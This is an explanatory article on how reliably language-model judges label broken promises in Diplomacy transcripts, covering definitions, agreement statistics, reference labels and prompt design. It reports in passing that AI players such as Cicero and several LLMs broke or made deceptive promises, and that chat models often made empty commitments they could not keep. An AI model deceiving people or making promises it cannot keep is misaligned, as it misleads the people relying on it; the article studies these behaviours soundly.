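# Reliability of language-model judges for labelling broken promises in game transcripts

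## What does a judge do when it labels a broken promise?

Diplomacy is a strategy board game in which seven players bargain with one another and then move their pieces at the same time. Researchers use it to study how people and AI systems negotiate, because players make promises in plain language and the game log records what they then do. In recent studies, language models play some or all of the seven sides. Reading the players' messages is slow, so researchers often use another language model, called a judge, to decide which messages contain promises and which of those promises the players broke in their later moves. Researchers then compare models by their betrayal rate, which is the number of broken promises divided by the total number of promises.

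### Messages and orders

Each player controls one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War and commands its armies and fleets on a map divided into provinces. Thirty-four provinces hold supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of these centres wins. A turn begins with negotiation, much of it private, in which players may say anything. Under Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), even a written agreement does not bind the player who made it. Every player then secretly writes an order for each unit, and all players reveal their orders together, so nobody can check whether an ally has kept a promise before writing their own orders.

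Three orders matter here. A unit that holds stays where it is. A unit that moves tries to enter a neighbouring province. A unit that supports gives up its own move to help another unit hold or move. This adds one point to the other unit's strength, according to Renegade Game Studios' *Diplomacy Quick Start Rules*. All units are equally strong, so an army attacking alone cannot push out an army that holds its ground, and a player needs support to take a defended province. If two armies try to enter the same empty province with equal force, both fall back to where they started. A support order must name the exact move it backs. If the other unit goes somewhere else, the support fails.

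One of the rulebook's diagrams shows a broken promise. Russia has told Germany that the Russian army will leave Prussia, but orders it to hold. Germany has ordered an army into Prussia and a fleet into the province that army would leave. Neither can move because the Russian army is still in Prussia.

### One exchange, three decisions

In an invented turn, France has an army in Burgundy, Germany has one in the Ruhr, and Belgium, which borders both, is empty. France writes privately to Germany: "Take Belgium from the Ruhr this spring. Burgundy will back you." Germany agrees and orders its army into Belgium. When the players reveal their orders, France's is A Bur–Bel, which sends the army in Burgundy to Belgium instead of supporting Germany's. The two armies have equal force, so Belgium stays empty.

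A judge first decides whether the message contains a promise, meaning a statement that commits the speaker to do or avoid something and is specific enough for the listener to rely on. "Burgundy will back you" is a promise, while "Take Belgium" is advice that commits France to nothing. Many messages fall between the two, such as "I'd like to see you in Belgium" or "we should look after each other in the west".

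The judge next matches the promise to an order. France's message did not include an order, so the judge must work out that A Bur S A Ruh–Bel (the army in Burgundy supports the army in the Ruhr moving to Belgium) would have kept the promise. To do this, it needs to know where the units are, who "you" is and which turn the promise covers. Players rarely supply all of this. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, annotated 8,878 utterances from human games to train a program that extracts intended moves. About half had no bearing on moves or alliances. Of the 4,466 that did, only 598 gave full information. The rest left out at least one detail, such as the type of unit, its location or what the speaker was agreeing to.

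Finally, the judge decides whether France broke its promise by comparing the order that would have kept it with the orders France submitted. The answer is easy here because France moved instead of supporting. Other cases are easy to get wrong because the orders and the results can suggest different verdicts. Suppose France had ordered the promised support, but an Italian army in Marseilles attacked Burgundy. That attack would cut the support even if it failed. If an English fleet also tried to enter Belgium that turn, Germany's army would be blocked, and a judge that looked only at the map might blame France. Now suppose France had ordered its army to hold. Germany would have entered an empty Belgium unaided and nothing would have looked wrong on the map, but France would still not have given the support it promised.

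The judge can do all of this without knowing why France acted as it did. Under the definition used here, a promise is broken when the speaker acts against it without first withdrawing or changing it, whatever the motive. Researchers dispute the details of this definition. A lie is a statement the speaker believes is false and makes in order to mislead. France may have lied, changed its mind after writing, or mistyped an order.

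### From labels to a betrayal rate

A judge can get each decision wrong separately, and the effect on the reported betrayal rate depends on which one it gets wrong. In a game where players broke 10 of 40 promises, the true betrayal rate is 25%. The table shows the rate a judge would report for such a game after each of several mistakes, taken alone.

| What the judge does | Labelled broken | Promises counted | Betrayal rate |
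|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| Misses 10 loosely worded promises that the players kept | 10 | 30 | 33% |
| Counts 10 friendly remarks as promises and labels them kept | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| Counts 10 friendly remarks as promises and labels them broken, since no order matches them | 20 | 50 | 40% |
| Matches 4 kept promises to the wrong order and labels them broken | 14 | 40 | 35% |
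| Labels 4 broken promises kept, because the turn ended well for the listener | 6 | 40 | 15% |

The judge that misses ten kept promises gives only correct verdicts, so a researcher who rereads every promise it labelled broken will find no mistakes. Its rate of broken promises is still eight points too high, because the missed promises are left out of the denominator. Mistakes can also cancel out. A judge that labels four kept promises as broken and four broken ones as kept still gives the correct rate of 25%, although a fifth of its verdicts are wrong.

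Even when a judge makes no mistakes, the rate of broken promises depends on the denominator. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games between people and Cicero, a Diplomacy-playing system built by Meta, and divided broken commitments by all messages sent. By that measure, people broke a commitment to another person in 1.5% of messages. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) used a promise tracker that divides by the number of promises, and reported averages from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. These figures don't show that language models break promises some thirty times as often as people, because most messages contain no promise to break.

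People read such studies to find differences like the 16 points between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi-K2, and the mistakes in the table moved the rate by 5 to 15 points. If a judge erred equally on every model, the ranking might stay the same. But one model may write blunt commitments and another friendly hints, and then the same judge will miss more promises from one than from the other.

People could do the labelling instead, but it would take a long time. Wongkamjan and colleagues collected 27,665 messages in two dozen games, and at a minute a message, one human coder (a person applying the same labelling rules as the judge) would need about 460 hours. The corpus in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) covers 4,000 games. Paid crowd workers are the traditional solution, but the crowd workers here interpreted the instructions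 differently from one another. On 128 messages that three experts had also labelled, Li and colleagues found that small language models came closer to the experts than the crowd workers did. This is a fair but limited argument for judges, because the labels concerned tactics such as apologies, compliments and reassurance, which a reader can find in the message alone, while identifying a broken promise also requires checking the orders.

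### Measuring the judge

To test a judge, researchers compare its labels with reference labels, which they treat as correct. These may come from the sender of the message, an expert, a crowd or a program. Suppose that 100 messages each contain one promise, and the judge flags promises as broken.

| | Reference: broken | Reference: kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Judge does not flag | 5 | 70 | 75 |
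| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate is how common the behaviour is according to the reference labels (20 in 100, or 0.20). Precision is the share of flagged items that the reference labels also mark as positive (15 of 25, or 0.60). Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the judge flags (15 of 20, or 0.75). Specificity is the share of negative cases that the judge does not flag (70 of 80, or 0.875). The judge would report a betrayal rate of 25%, compared with 20% in the reference labels.

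Wongkamjan and colleagues built a program to detect broken commitments, though it was not a language-model judge of the kind discussed here. Its recall was 0.71, so it found about seven in ten of the broken commitments. Its precision was 0.51, so about half of what it flagged was not a broken commitment.

The simplest overall score is raw agreement, the share of items on which the judge and the reference give the same label. In the table it is 15 plus 70 out of 100, or 85%. A judge that never flags a broken promise would still score 80%, because it would agree with the reference on all 80 kept promises.

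Cohen's kappa deals with this by subtracting the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance if each kept to their own overall rate of flagging:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge flags 25% of the promises and the reference flags 20%, so by chance both would flag 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 of them and both would leave 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60 unflagged. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.65. Observed agreement is 0.85, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is chance level, which is the score of the judge that never flags anything.

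Precision and kappa both depend on the base rate, so they can change when a judge moves from one set of games to another, even if its recall and specificity stay the same. If the players break only 4 promises in 100, the same judge catches 3 of the 4 and wrongly flags 12 of the 96 that were kept. Precision drops from 0.60 to 0.20 and kappa from 0.57 to 0.27, while raw agreement rises slightly to 87%. The reported betrayal rate is 15%, nearly four times the true rate.

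*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on public benchmarks where a judge compares two answers to the same question. Raw agreement exceeded kappa by about 10 percentage points on average on RewardBench. The gap was about 39 points on MT-Bench, where judges with 85% raw agreement had a kappa near 0.48. Chance agreement can't explain all of the MT-Bench gap. MT-Bench has three labels (first answer, second answer, tie), and if they were equally common, chance agreement would be about a third and 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The paper left ties out of the raw figure, which probably explains much of the difference. Raw agreement is still clearly higher than kappa, and if a study of broken promises reports only raw agreement, readers can't tell a discerning judge from one that rarely flags anything.

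### Reliability and validity

High agreement doesn't show that a judge's labels are right. A judge is reliable if it gives the same label when it labels the same item again, and valid if that label is right. The difference is clearest when a judge has a consistent bias. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, the highest of the judges they tested for consistency. It also had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges, with the share of its verdicts going to the answer in one position about 19 percentage points away from an even split. On JudgeBench, a benchmark with objectively correct answers, its kappa against the reference labels was 0.289.

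Promises in a transcript do not come in pairs, so this particular bias has no direct counterpart in Diplomacy, but a judge can still repeat the same error. A judge that mistakes cut support for betrayal will do so every time it labels the same turn, and a majority vote over repeated runs will return the same wrong label. Repetition does help with errors that vary from run to run. If two runs disagree on a yes-or-no label, one must be wrong, so poor repeatability is enough reason to reject a judge, but accepting one also requires evidence that its labels are correct.

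Published checks do not always make this distinction. Duffy and colleagues support their promise tracker with a kappa of 0.5 on 50 messages, but that figure measures agreement among three runs of GPT-4o at different randomness settings, with no human labels. Kappa is calculated the same way whether the second set of labels comes from a rerun, another model, a crowd worker or an expert who has read the orders, but it is evidence of validity only when those labels are likely to be right.

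## What counts as a broken promise, and do people agree on it?

A judge and a human coder can agree about broken promises only if they use the same definition. Suppose again that France promises Germany that the French army in Burgundy will support a German move into Belgium. That message could have several different histories.

| What happened on France's side | Broken promise? | Lie? |
|---|---|---|
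| France already planned to take Belgium itself when it wrote | Yes | Yes |
| France meant it, then sent the army to defend Marseilles and told nobody | Yes | No |
| France meant it and entered the wrong order | Yes | No |
| France meant it, changed its mind and told Germany in time | No | No |
| France planned to betray Germany, lost its nerve and gave the support | No | Yes |

People could dispute whether the silent change of plan in the second row broke a promise, since France never meant to mislead anyone. Wongkamjan and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Germany agrees to move to Sweden but goes to Denmark to defend against France, without telling England. They count this as a broken commitment, their term for a broken promise, because England may have chosen its own orders based on the agreement. That seems right for a study of negotiation, since Germany's silence leaves England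 just as exposed as a lie would.

Counting honest mistakes as broken promises is harder to justify, because a player who types the wrong province has not betrayed anyone in the ordinary sense. But a coder usually learns about the mistake from the player who made it, and players lie about this too, so a coder who excuses every claimed mistake will excuse some false ones. In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) collected twelve games in which people marked each message they sent as true or as a lie. One player apologised for some orders, claiming that they were old and had been left unchanged by mistake, but marked the apology as a lie. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists this apology among the false excuses in the data.

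If mistakes count as broken promises, a betrayal rate measures how often a player fails to keep a promise, whatever the reason. A language model that keeps confusing provinces can then score as badly as one that breaks its promises deliberately.

### Promises nobody could keep

Suppose France had promised support into Kiel from Burgundy. A unit can support a move only into a province it could enter itself, and Burgundy does not border Kiel, so no valid order could keep the promise. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an empty commitment, meaning a promise that the speaker has no means of carrying out. Its example is a chatbot that says it will remind the user tomorrow, although it runs only when the user writes to it. A coder can identify an empty commitment when it is made, from what the speaker is able to do, but has to wait for the orders to identify a broken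 promise.

A promise can be empty because the speaker cannot do what was promised, because it falls due when the speaker will not be running, or because it concerns what somebody else will do. All three could occur in Diplomacy. The promise about Kiel is empty for the first reason. An agent that promises to pass on Italy's reply cannot do so if the reply comes after the agent has sent its last message of the turn. If France assures Germany that England will leave the North Sea, the promise is empty because France does not control England's fleets.

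Small models make such promises often, at least as chat assistants. Tang and colleagues gave four open models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, requests such as reminders and callbacks. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, they made an empty commitment in 37.2% of their replies. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, did so in 4.4%, although it judged its own replies. These percentages can't be assumed to hold in a board game, but they are high enough that a labelling pipeline needs a policy for such promises.

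Unless the pipeline handles impossible promises separately, it will search the valid orders for a move that cannot be there and count the promise as broken. If four of the ten broken promises in a game with 40 promises were impossible, removing them would lower the betrayal rate from 25% to 17% (6 of 36). Researchers studying treachery should count impossible promises separately, but those measuring how often an agent keeps its promises may prefer to leave them in, provided they report doing so.

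### A rule that a program can apply

Wongkamjan and colleagues define a broken commitment formally. Let *a* be an action that one player promises to another, and let *A* be the set of orders the first player finally submits. Then

BC(*a*, *A*) = 1 if *a* is not in *A*, and 0 if it is.

A value of 1 means that the player broke the commitment. Agreeing to someone else's proposal counts as making a promise. In the Belgium example, *a* is A Bur S A Ruh–Bel, while *A* contains A Bur–Bel, so the value is 1. The formula does not include motives or results, so if France orders the support and Italy cuts it, *a* is still in *A* and the value is correctly 0.

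The difficulty is extracting *a* from a message in English. Wongkamjan and colleagues trained a parser to convert messages into abstract meaning representation (AMR), a graph of who does what to whom. They added Diplomacy concepts such as betraying and threatening to the standard vocabulary, and their annotators could see the sender, the recipient, the season and the map where available. They scored the parser with SMATCH, which measures the overlap between its graph and the annotator's on a scale from 0 to 100. A general-purpose parser scored 22.8, and training on Diplomacy messages raised this to 61.9. Giving the parser the sender and recipient, replacing pronouns with country names and spelling out abbreviated provinces raised it to 66.6.

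That still leaves plenty of room for error. If the parser gets one province wrong in an otherwise correct graph, it produces an order the player never promised. That order will usually be missing from the player's final orders, so the rule will count it as a broken promise.

Experts then checked the detector, meaning the parser and the rule together, on 4,792 messages from the games with Cicero.

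| | Detector flags | Detector does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Expert sees a lie | 20 | 8 |
| Expert sees no lie | 19 | 4,745 |

Although there are thousands of messages, the detector's precision of 0.51 is based on only 39 flags, and its recall of 0.71 on only 28 true cases. The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.36 to 0.66 for precision and 0.53 to 0.85 for recall. Raw agreement is 99.4%, but kappa is 0.59.

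The experts and the detector also used different criteria. The experts judged whether a message was a lie, while the detector looked for a promised action missing from the orders. If the detector correctly caught a promise broken by honest mistake, it would be scored as a false alarm when the expert saw no lie. If a player lied about an alliance without naming a move, the detector would miss the lie because it was built to find only broken promises about moves. Wongkamjan and colleagues blame the low precision on parsing errors and on a definition limited to moves. The mismatch in criteria may also have lowered both scores, but the table can't show by how much.

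### Where coders have to choose

Neither the parser nor the formula handles conditional promises correctly. In one exchange, Turkey offered to cooperate if Italy retreated from Serbia to Budapest. Italy replied, "I will do that if Serbia gets dislodged", meaning if an attack forced its unit out. The parser turned this into a promise to move to Serbia, and the detector flagged Italy for not moving there. A perfect parser would not have solved the problem, because the formula can't represent conditions. If nobody attacks Serbia, the condition is never met, and a coder has to decide whether to count the promise as kept or leave it out. If 8 of the 30 kept promises in the 40-promise game had conditions that were never met, leaving them out would raise the betrayal rate from 25% to 31% (10 of 32). The higher figure is better for showing how players behave when a promise binds them.

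Simultaneous orders complicate some conditional promises further. A player in the Peskov games offered to move on Picardy, but only if the other player moved on Belgium. Neither could see the other's orders before writing their own. If both stayed put, the first player broke no promise, even though they had marked the message as a lie.

Proposals that begin with "let's" are hard to count. "Let's work together on England" is too vague for a coder to check. "Let's both stay out of Galicia" is specific, but it is only an offer until the other player accepts. After that, both players have promised something, so one coder may record one promise and another may record two. Tang and colleagues separate offers from promises. When they compared their language-model detector with existing human labels for "commissive" utterances, a class that also includes accepting and declining offers, kappa was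 only 0.10 on 300 utterances. The detector may have made mistakes, but the researchers had expected low agreement because the two schemes define their categories differently.

The meaning of a bare "yes" depends on the messages before it. Wongkamjan and colleagues' annotators found 562 agreements that did not say what the speaker was agreeing to. Their parser sometimes output a made-up move for replies such as "Sure", and the detector used only one earlier message, so it could not connect a "yes" to a plan the players had worked out before that. Even a reader with the full conversation may be unsure whether a reply is a promise. When Germany told England that it would try to move to the English Channel, England answered "Sure", which could have been a promise to stay out of the Channel or just an acknowledgement.

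When a player promises to avoid something, the coder has to look for a forbidden order rather than a missing one. For example, Germany asked France whether they could keep Burgundy clear, and France agreed but then moved there. Dozens of different orders would have kept Burgundy clear, so no specific promised order was missing. The detector did flag France, although the published formula describes only missing orders.

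France had marked its reply as true. England had also marked its message as true when it told Germany that it was holding London, shortly before its army there left for Edinburgh. Both players may have meant what they wrote and later changed their minds, but both messages count as broken promises under the definition used for judges. England's is the weaker case because it was describing its own plan, which some coders would call news rather than a promise. The sensible test is whether Germany could reasonably have based an order on the message.

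The rule misses the most when players agree to an alliance without naming a move. Turkey proposed an alliance and Italy answered "Of course!", adding that it was open to working against Austria as long as Turkey did not build too many fleets. According to Wongkamjan and colleagues, Italy was deceiving Turkey. No single order would have kept or broken this agreement, so the detector had nothing to compare, and they note that people often lie about relationships. Duffy and colleagues' promise tracker counts indirect violations and failures to act as well as direct violations, so it can catch an ally who quietly helps the other side. But the judge must then decide how much inaction breaks an alliance, and two careful coders could easily disagree about that. Counting broken alliances separately from broken promises about moves would at least keep this disagreement out of the main rate.

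The last hard case is a promise that ends before the orders are due. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, hold that a promise belongs to the person who receives it, and that only that person, or somebody with authority from them or from the rules in force, can release the speaker. If Germany writes "don't bother with Belgium", France is released from its promise. A hint such as "looks like I won't need Belgium after all" also releases France. If France itself announces that it will not give the support, the promise still binds it, and the announcement is only a warning that France is about to break it.

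The definition used for judges is more lenient because it lets a speaker withdraw a promise by saying so. This suits Diplomacy, where the harm comes from letting a listener write orders based on a false expectation. A warning prevents that harm only if the listener still has time to change orders, so a coder needs the times of the messages as well as their text. A pipeline could accept only withdrawals that meet this condition and record them separately for readers who hold the stricter view. The formula compares a message with the orders and does not account for a later message that cancels the promise.

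Messages from third parties also complicate what counts as a broken promise. If England tells France that Germany no longer wants the support France promised, Wei and colleagues would have France check with Germany. If France instead believes England and drops the support, it has broken its promise in good faith. Language models are prone to this mistake. In simulated workplace chats with no stated policy on who could cancel a request, Qwen3.8-27B dropped a promise on a colleague's direct word in 89% of runs, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83%. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B made the opposite error, carrying out a promise in 69% of runs after the person it was made to had cancelled it. In Diplomacy, this error would look like a kept promise, although the listener had asked for something else.

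### Suspicion and conduct in 24 games

Wongkamjan and colleagues also had the human players label messages as they saw them. Players marked every message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and every message they received as true or a lie. Each of the 24 games had two to four people, with Cicero in the remaining seats, and players had ten minutes to negotiate each turn. The organisers told everyone beforehand that a computer was playing.

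Human players marked 1,005 of the 6,960 messages they received from Cicero as lies (14.4%), about twice the rate for messages from other people (162 of 2,276, or 7.1%). The detector, by contrast, flagged people more often than Cicero.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Flagged as broken commitments | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
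| Cicero to person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% |

About half of these flags may be false alarms, because the detector wrongly flagged 0.4% of innocent messages in the expert check. If that error rate were the same for people and Cicero, the true gap between them would be wider than the table shows. If the parser made more errors on messages written by people, some of the gap would be an artefact. The expert check pools messages from both, so we can't tell from it which is the case. People probably still broke more commitments, given the twofold difference.

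Recipients were little better at detecting lies when the sender was a person. People told 45 deliberate lies to other people, and the recipients caught five. Only 3% of the recipients' 162 suspicions were correct, and the same number of random guesses would have caught about three lies.

Players may have been reacting to who was talking. By the end of a game, they could identify Cicero fairly reliably, with an F-score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.81. In a survey with 42 responses, 45% agreed that human players communicated transparently, and only 17% agreed that the AI players did. Using perceived lies as reference labels would therefore give a judge a higher score for labelling messages as lies because they sound like Cicero's. The same judge could give a machine player a high betrayal rate regardless of its orders.

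The players' deliberate lies also differ from their broken commitments. People marked 273 messages to Cicero as lies. The authors divide both lie counts by all the messages people sent, which gives 3.7% for lies to Cicero and 0.6% for lies to people. Dividing by the messages sent to each kind of recipient gives 5.3% and 2.0%, a smaller but still clear contrast. Yet people did not break commitments to Cicero more often than to each other, and the small difference in the table could be chance. Anyone who treated lies and broken promises as the same thing would therefore draw different conclusions from these games depending on which they counted.

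### Whose label should count as correct?

The people who supply reference labels do not all have access to the same facts.

| Who labels | What they can know | What they cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| The sender, when writing | Whether they believe the message and plan to act on it | Whether they will change their mind before the orders |
| The receiver, when reading | How the message came across after earlier dealings | The sender's plans and orders |
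| An expert with the messages, map and orders | Whether the orders match the promise | What the sender intended |
| A crowd worker with a single sentence | Whether the wording sounds like a plan | The board, the conversation and the orders |

The sender of a message knows best whether it is a lie. In the Peskov data, senders marked 842 of 17,289 messages as lies, about 5%. Most of these were probably not false promises about moves. In their 2025 paper, which uses the data to test a deception detector, Wongkamjan and colleagues sorted the lies by keyword and found words such as "support", "attack" or "hold" in only 286 of them. This method is crude, since it would miss a false promise that consisted of the word "Deal" and would include a lie about somebody else's attack. But if two-thirds of the lies never mention a move, a judge of broken promises should not be expected to find them all,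 and its score against these labels is a poor measure of how well it detects broken promises.

Senders and experts rarely mark the same messages as lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues compared their labels on 1,611 messages that people had sent in a sample from four of the Cicero games. The senders marked 75 as lies and the experts marked 16, with only three in common. Raw agreement is 95%, but kappa works out to about 0.05. Receivers and experts also agreed little. Of 1,868 messages, the receivers suspected 289 and the experts marked 12, with five in common and a kappa of about 0.02. Wongkamjan and colleagues treat this as evidence that players' labels are not always correct, but it is at least as likely that the players were answering a different question. The instructions let senders mark hedging about alliances, falsehoods about other players and anything else they felt was deceptive, and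 much of that does not show up in the orders.

Machine players add a difficulty, because Cicero did not mark its own messages. The researchers recorded its planned moves and asked people to enter theirs before negotiation began. They wanted to use these plans to measure persuasion, counting a player as persuaded if the final orders included a suggested move that was not in the original plan. The plans could also help separate lies from changes of mind. If France planned A Bur–Bel before the talks, promised support during them and then ordered A Bur–Bel, France probably lied. If France had planned the support all along, a late change of mind is more plausible. Neither explanation is certain, because a player can change plans twice in ten minutes.

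Crowd workers struggled with a simpler task than labelling broken promises. In *It Takes Two to Negotiate*, Jaidka, Ahuja and Ng (2023) had five crowd workers label each of 16,000 sentences from the Peskov games for negotiation strategies. All the sentences came from messages that senders had marked as true. The researchers required at least 75% agreement between pairs of workers and an estimated accuracy above 0.65. Only one of the four labels, reasoning, met both conditions. The label for discussing the speaker's or recipient's moves had the highest agreement, at 81%, but an estimated accuracy of only 0.63, so the workers often agreed on the wrong answer.

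Jaidka and colleagues then simplified the instructions, split the label for moves in two and hired five annotators with master's degrees in linguistics, who relabelled about 6,000 sentences. The label closest to a promise is "speaker's move", which covers a player's plans, thoughts and goals. Even these annotators agreed on it only 74% of the time, just under the original threshold, but the researchers still used the label. It applies to about a quarter of the sentences in the final data. If the annotators used it that often, they would agree 62% of the time by chance, and kappa would be only about 0.31.

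Other experts have agreed more closely. The three who labelled tactics for Li and colleagues reached 0.678 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance like kappa but is less sensitive to rare labels. Two annotators in Tang and colleagues' study reached a kappa of 0.94 when they sorted chatbot replies into outcomes such as an empty commitment, a false claim or an honest refusal. Their written protocol stated which kinds of statement did not count as promises and which outcome took priority when several applied. The protocol cannot be the only reason for the high agreement, because the material was also easier to label, with single requests instead of long negotiations.

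There is less evidence on whether people agree about broken promises in Diplomacy. The expert check of the detector has one verdict per message and no measure of how often two experts would agree. When a language-model judge disagrees with those verdicts, readers cannot tell how often a second expert would have disagreed with them too.

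## How much depends on the judge's instructions?

A language-model judge takes its definition of a broken promise from its prompt, so whoever words the prompt makes the choices that human coders disagree about. Duffy and colleagues published both prompts behind their promise tracker, so readers can work out how each clause affects the labels.

The tracker was run on eight games for each of four models, with that model always playing France. After each turn's negotiations, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reads France's messages and records any promises, giving each a confidence score between 0 and 1. If it finds several, the tracker keeps only the one with the highest score. A second call to GPT-4o compares that promise only with France's next orders and labels it kept or broken.

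Keeping only the promise detected with the highest confidence changes what the betrayal rate measures. The paper does not specify whether the tracker picks one promise per message or one per turn. If it picks one per turn, and France promises peace to England and support to Germany in the same turn, the tracker discards one of those promises. GPT-4o probably assigns the highest confidence to blunt promises, so the rate may measure how often players break their bluntest promises rather than all of their promises.

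The average share of promises labelled broken ranges from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2, but the share differs greatly between types of promise. In the table, the first figure is the share of promises of that type labelled broken, and the figure in brackets is that type's share of all the model's promises.

| Type of promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral-Small | Kimi-K2 |
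|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 10.4% (41.8%) | 25.3% (48.8%) | 23.2% (31.9%) | 29.9% (30.4%) |
| Defence | 18.9% (14.7%) | 34.1% (7.9%) | 28.7% (27.8%) | 49.3% (13.3%) |
| Offence | 59.8% (25.2%) | 62.3% (25.6%) | 78.1% (5.4%) | 61.6% (47.9%) |
| Support | 65.8% (18.3%) | 74.4% (17.7%) | 76.0% (35.0%) | 71.8% (8.4%) |

Kimi-K2 has the highest average rate of broken promises partly because nearly half its promises were offensive ones, which all four models usually broke. Mistral-Small broke offensive and support promises more often than Kimi-K2 did, yet its overall rate works out to about 46%. If Mistral-Small had made Kimi-K2's mix of promises and broken each type as often as it did, its overall rate would have been about 55%, the highest of the four. The ranking therefore depends on the mix of promise types, which depends on both what the players wrote and what the first judge counts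 as a promise.

### What the first prompt counts as a promise

The first prompt lists four kinds of statement to look for. Explicit commitments, such as "I will..." and "I won't...", are uncontroversial. The other three are "implicit agreements", such as "Let's..." and "We should...", conditional promises, and any "future-oriented cooperation statement". The judge also records how specific each promise is, and one permitted answer is "general", which covers vague or broad commitments.

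The prompt's definition is much wider than the one used here, which requires a promise to be specific enough for the listener to rely on. "We should talk again before autumn" would count as a promise on two of the prompt's four grounds. The prompt also doesn't list things that are not promises or specify whether the listener must accept a proposal before it counts. If Kimi-K2 tends to propose attacks with "Let's...", that one clause could account for many of its offensive promises.

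The types also overlap. The prompt puts non-aggression pacts under defence and non-interference under neutrality, so a promise to stay out of Burgundy could go under either. An offer to support Germany into Belgium fits both "support" and "offence", which includes coordinated attacks. How the judge classifies these cases affects every figure in the table above, but not the overall betrayal rate.

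The order in which the judge gives its answer may matter as much as the definitions. Both prompts ask for the label and confidence before the explanation. GPT-4o writes its answer from left to right and does no separate reasoning beforehand, so the explanation comes too late to influence the label. Asking for the explanation first would be an easy change. Earlier research reviewed in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) found that step-by-step reasoning brought judges closer to human labels.

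### What the second prompt counts as a break

The second prompt lists direct violations, such as attacking after promising not to; indirect violations, such as supporting someone else's attack; and failures to act, such as withholding support. The last item is "Context matters (was the promiser under severe pressure?)".

Three invented messages, each from a different turn, show how much depends on three of these clauses.

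| France's message | France's order | One version of the clause | Another version |
|---|---|---|---|
| To England, which does not reply: "Let's both stay out of the Channel." | The fleet in Brest moves to the English Channel | "Let's..." counts as a promise: **broken** | A proposal counts only once the other side accepts: **no promise** |
| To Germany: "Burgundy will back you into Belgium." | The army in Burgundy holds | Failure to act counts as a break: **broken** | Only hostile orders count: **kept** |
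| To Germany: "I won't enter Burgundy." | With English armies in Gascony and Picardy, the army in Marseilles moves to Burgundy to help defend Paris | Pressure is no excuse: **broken** | Severe pressure excuses the move: **kept** |

With the first version of every clause, France broke all three of its promises. With the second version, it made two promises and kept both, so its betrayal rate falls from 100% to 0% even though the messages and orders are the same. Under the definition used here, the first message does not count and the other two are broken promises.

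Duffy and colleagues' prompts clearly follow the first version for "Let's..." and for failure to act. They are less clear about pressure. The pressure clause is listed among the things to consider when deciding whether France kept its promise, which suggests that pressure can excuse a break. But the judge must also choose a "betrayal context", and one of the options is a promise broken under an immediate threat to survival, which suggests that such a promise still counts as broken. GPT-4o could follow either reading and switch between them from one message to the next. If it does excuse players under pressure, a model that plays badly will look more honest because it will be under pressure more often.

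The judge is also limited to answering true or false when asked whether France kept the promise, so it cannot record that a condition was never met, that the promise was impossible, or that France tried and failed. The template has slots for the promises and the later actions, but not for the map or other messages, so the second judge has no obvious way to tell whether France withdrew its promise in time.

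The loose definition of a promise and the strict definition of a break can also combine to produce a broken-promise label where few people would see a betrayal. Suppose France writes "We should work together against England" and then spends the turn defending itself against Italy. The first prompt allows the message to count as a promise, and the second allows the lack of an attack on England to count as a failure to act.

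### Betrayals or failed orders?

Each of the four models broke 66% to 76% of its support promises and kept most of its neutrality promises. Duffy and colleagues interpret this pattern as an "emergent understanding of strategic cost", in which models readily promise what is easy to keep and break the promises that would most restrict them. But a player that meant to keep its word could produce some of the same pattern by making mistakes.

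In the benchmark games, the game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of orders, depending on the model. When a player submits an invalid order, the software prompts the player again and, if that fails, makes the unit hold. A player that tried to give promised support but wrote the order incorrectly would therefore look the same as one that had refused. A player that promised neutrality but wrote an invalid attack order would look as if it had kept its promise, because its unit held.

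Support orders probably fail more often than the average order. Duffy and colleagues note that the models rarely used support orders and that the ones they wrote were "frequently invalid". The prompt for writing orders lists each unit's possible moves and the ways to support the player's own units, but not the ways to support other powers' units. Players must work those out themselves to keep a promise to support an ally.

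A short calculation shows how much this could explain. Let *a* be the share of support promises that a player tries to keep, and *v* the share of those attempts that produce an invalid order. Then

share labelled broken = 1 − *a*(1 − *v*)

Suppose the judge labels 70% of support promises broken. If 10% of attempts were invalid, *a* would be about 0.33, and failed attempts would account for only 3 of the 70 percentage points. If half of all attempts were invalid, *a* would be 0.60 and failed attempts would account for 30 points. So the general error rate cannot explain the result, but a much higher error rate for support orders could explain much of it. Duffy and colleagues do not report the rate for support orders separately.

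Carelessness would also produce the pattern. A player that ignored every promise would still keep most promises of neutrality, because most possible orders leave a given neighbour alone, but it would break most support promises, because only one order for the unit can keep them. Players might also forget promises. After each negotiation they write a private summary, and they are told that they will not see the full negotiation log when they write their orders. They could easily fail to act on a promise they left out of the summary.

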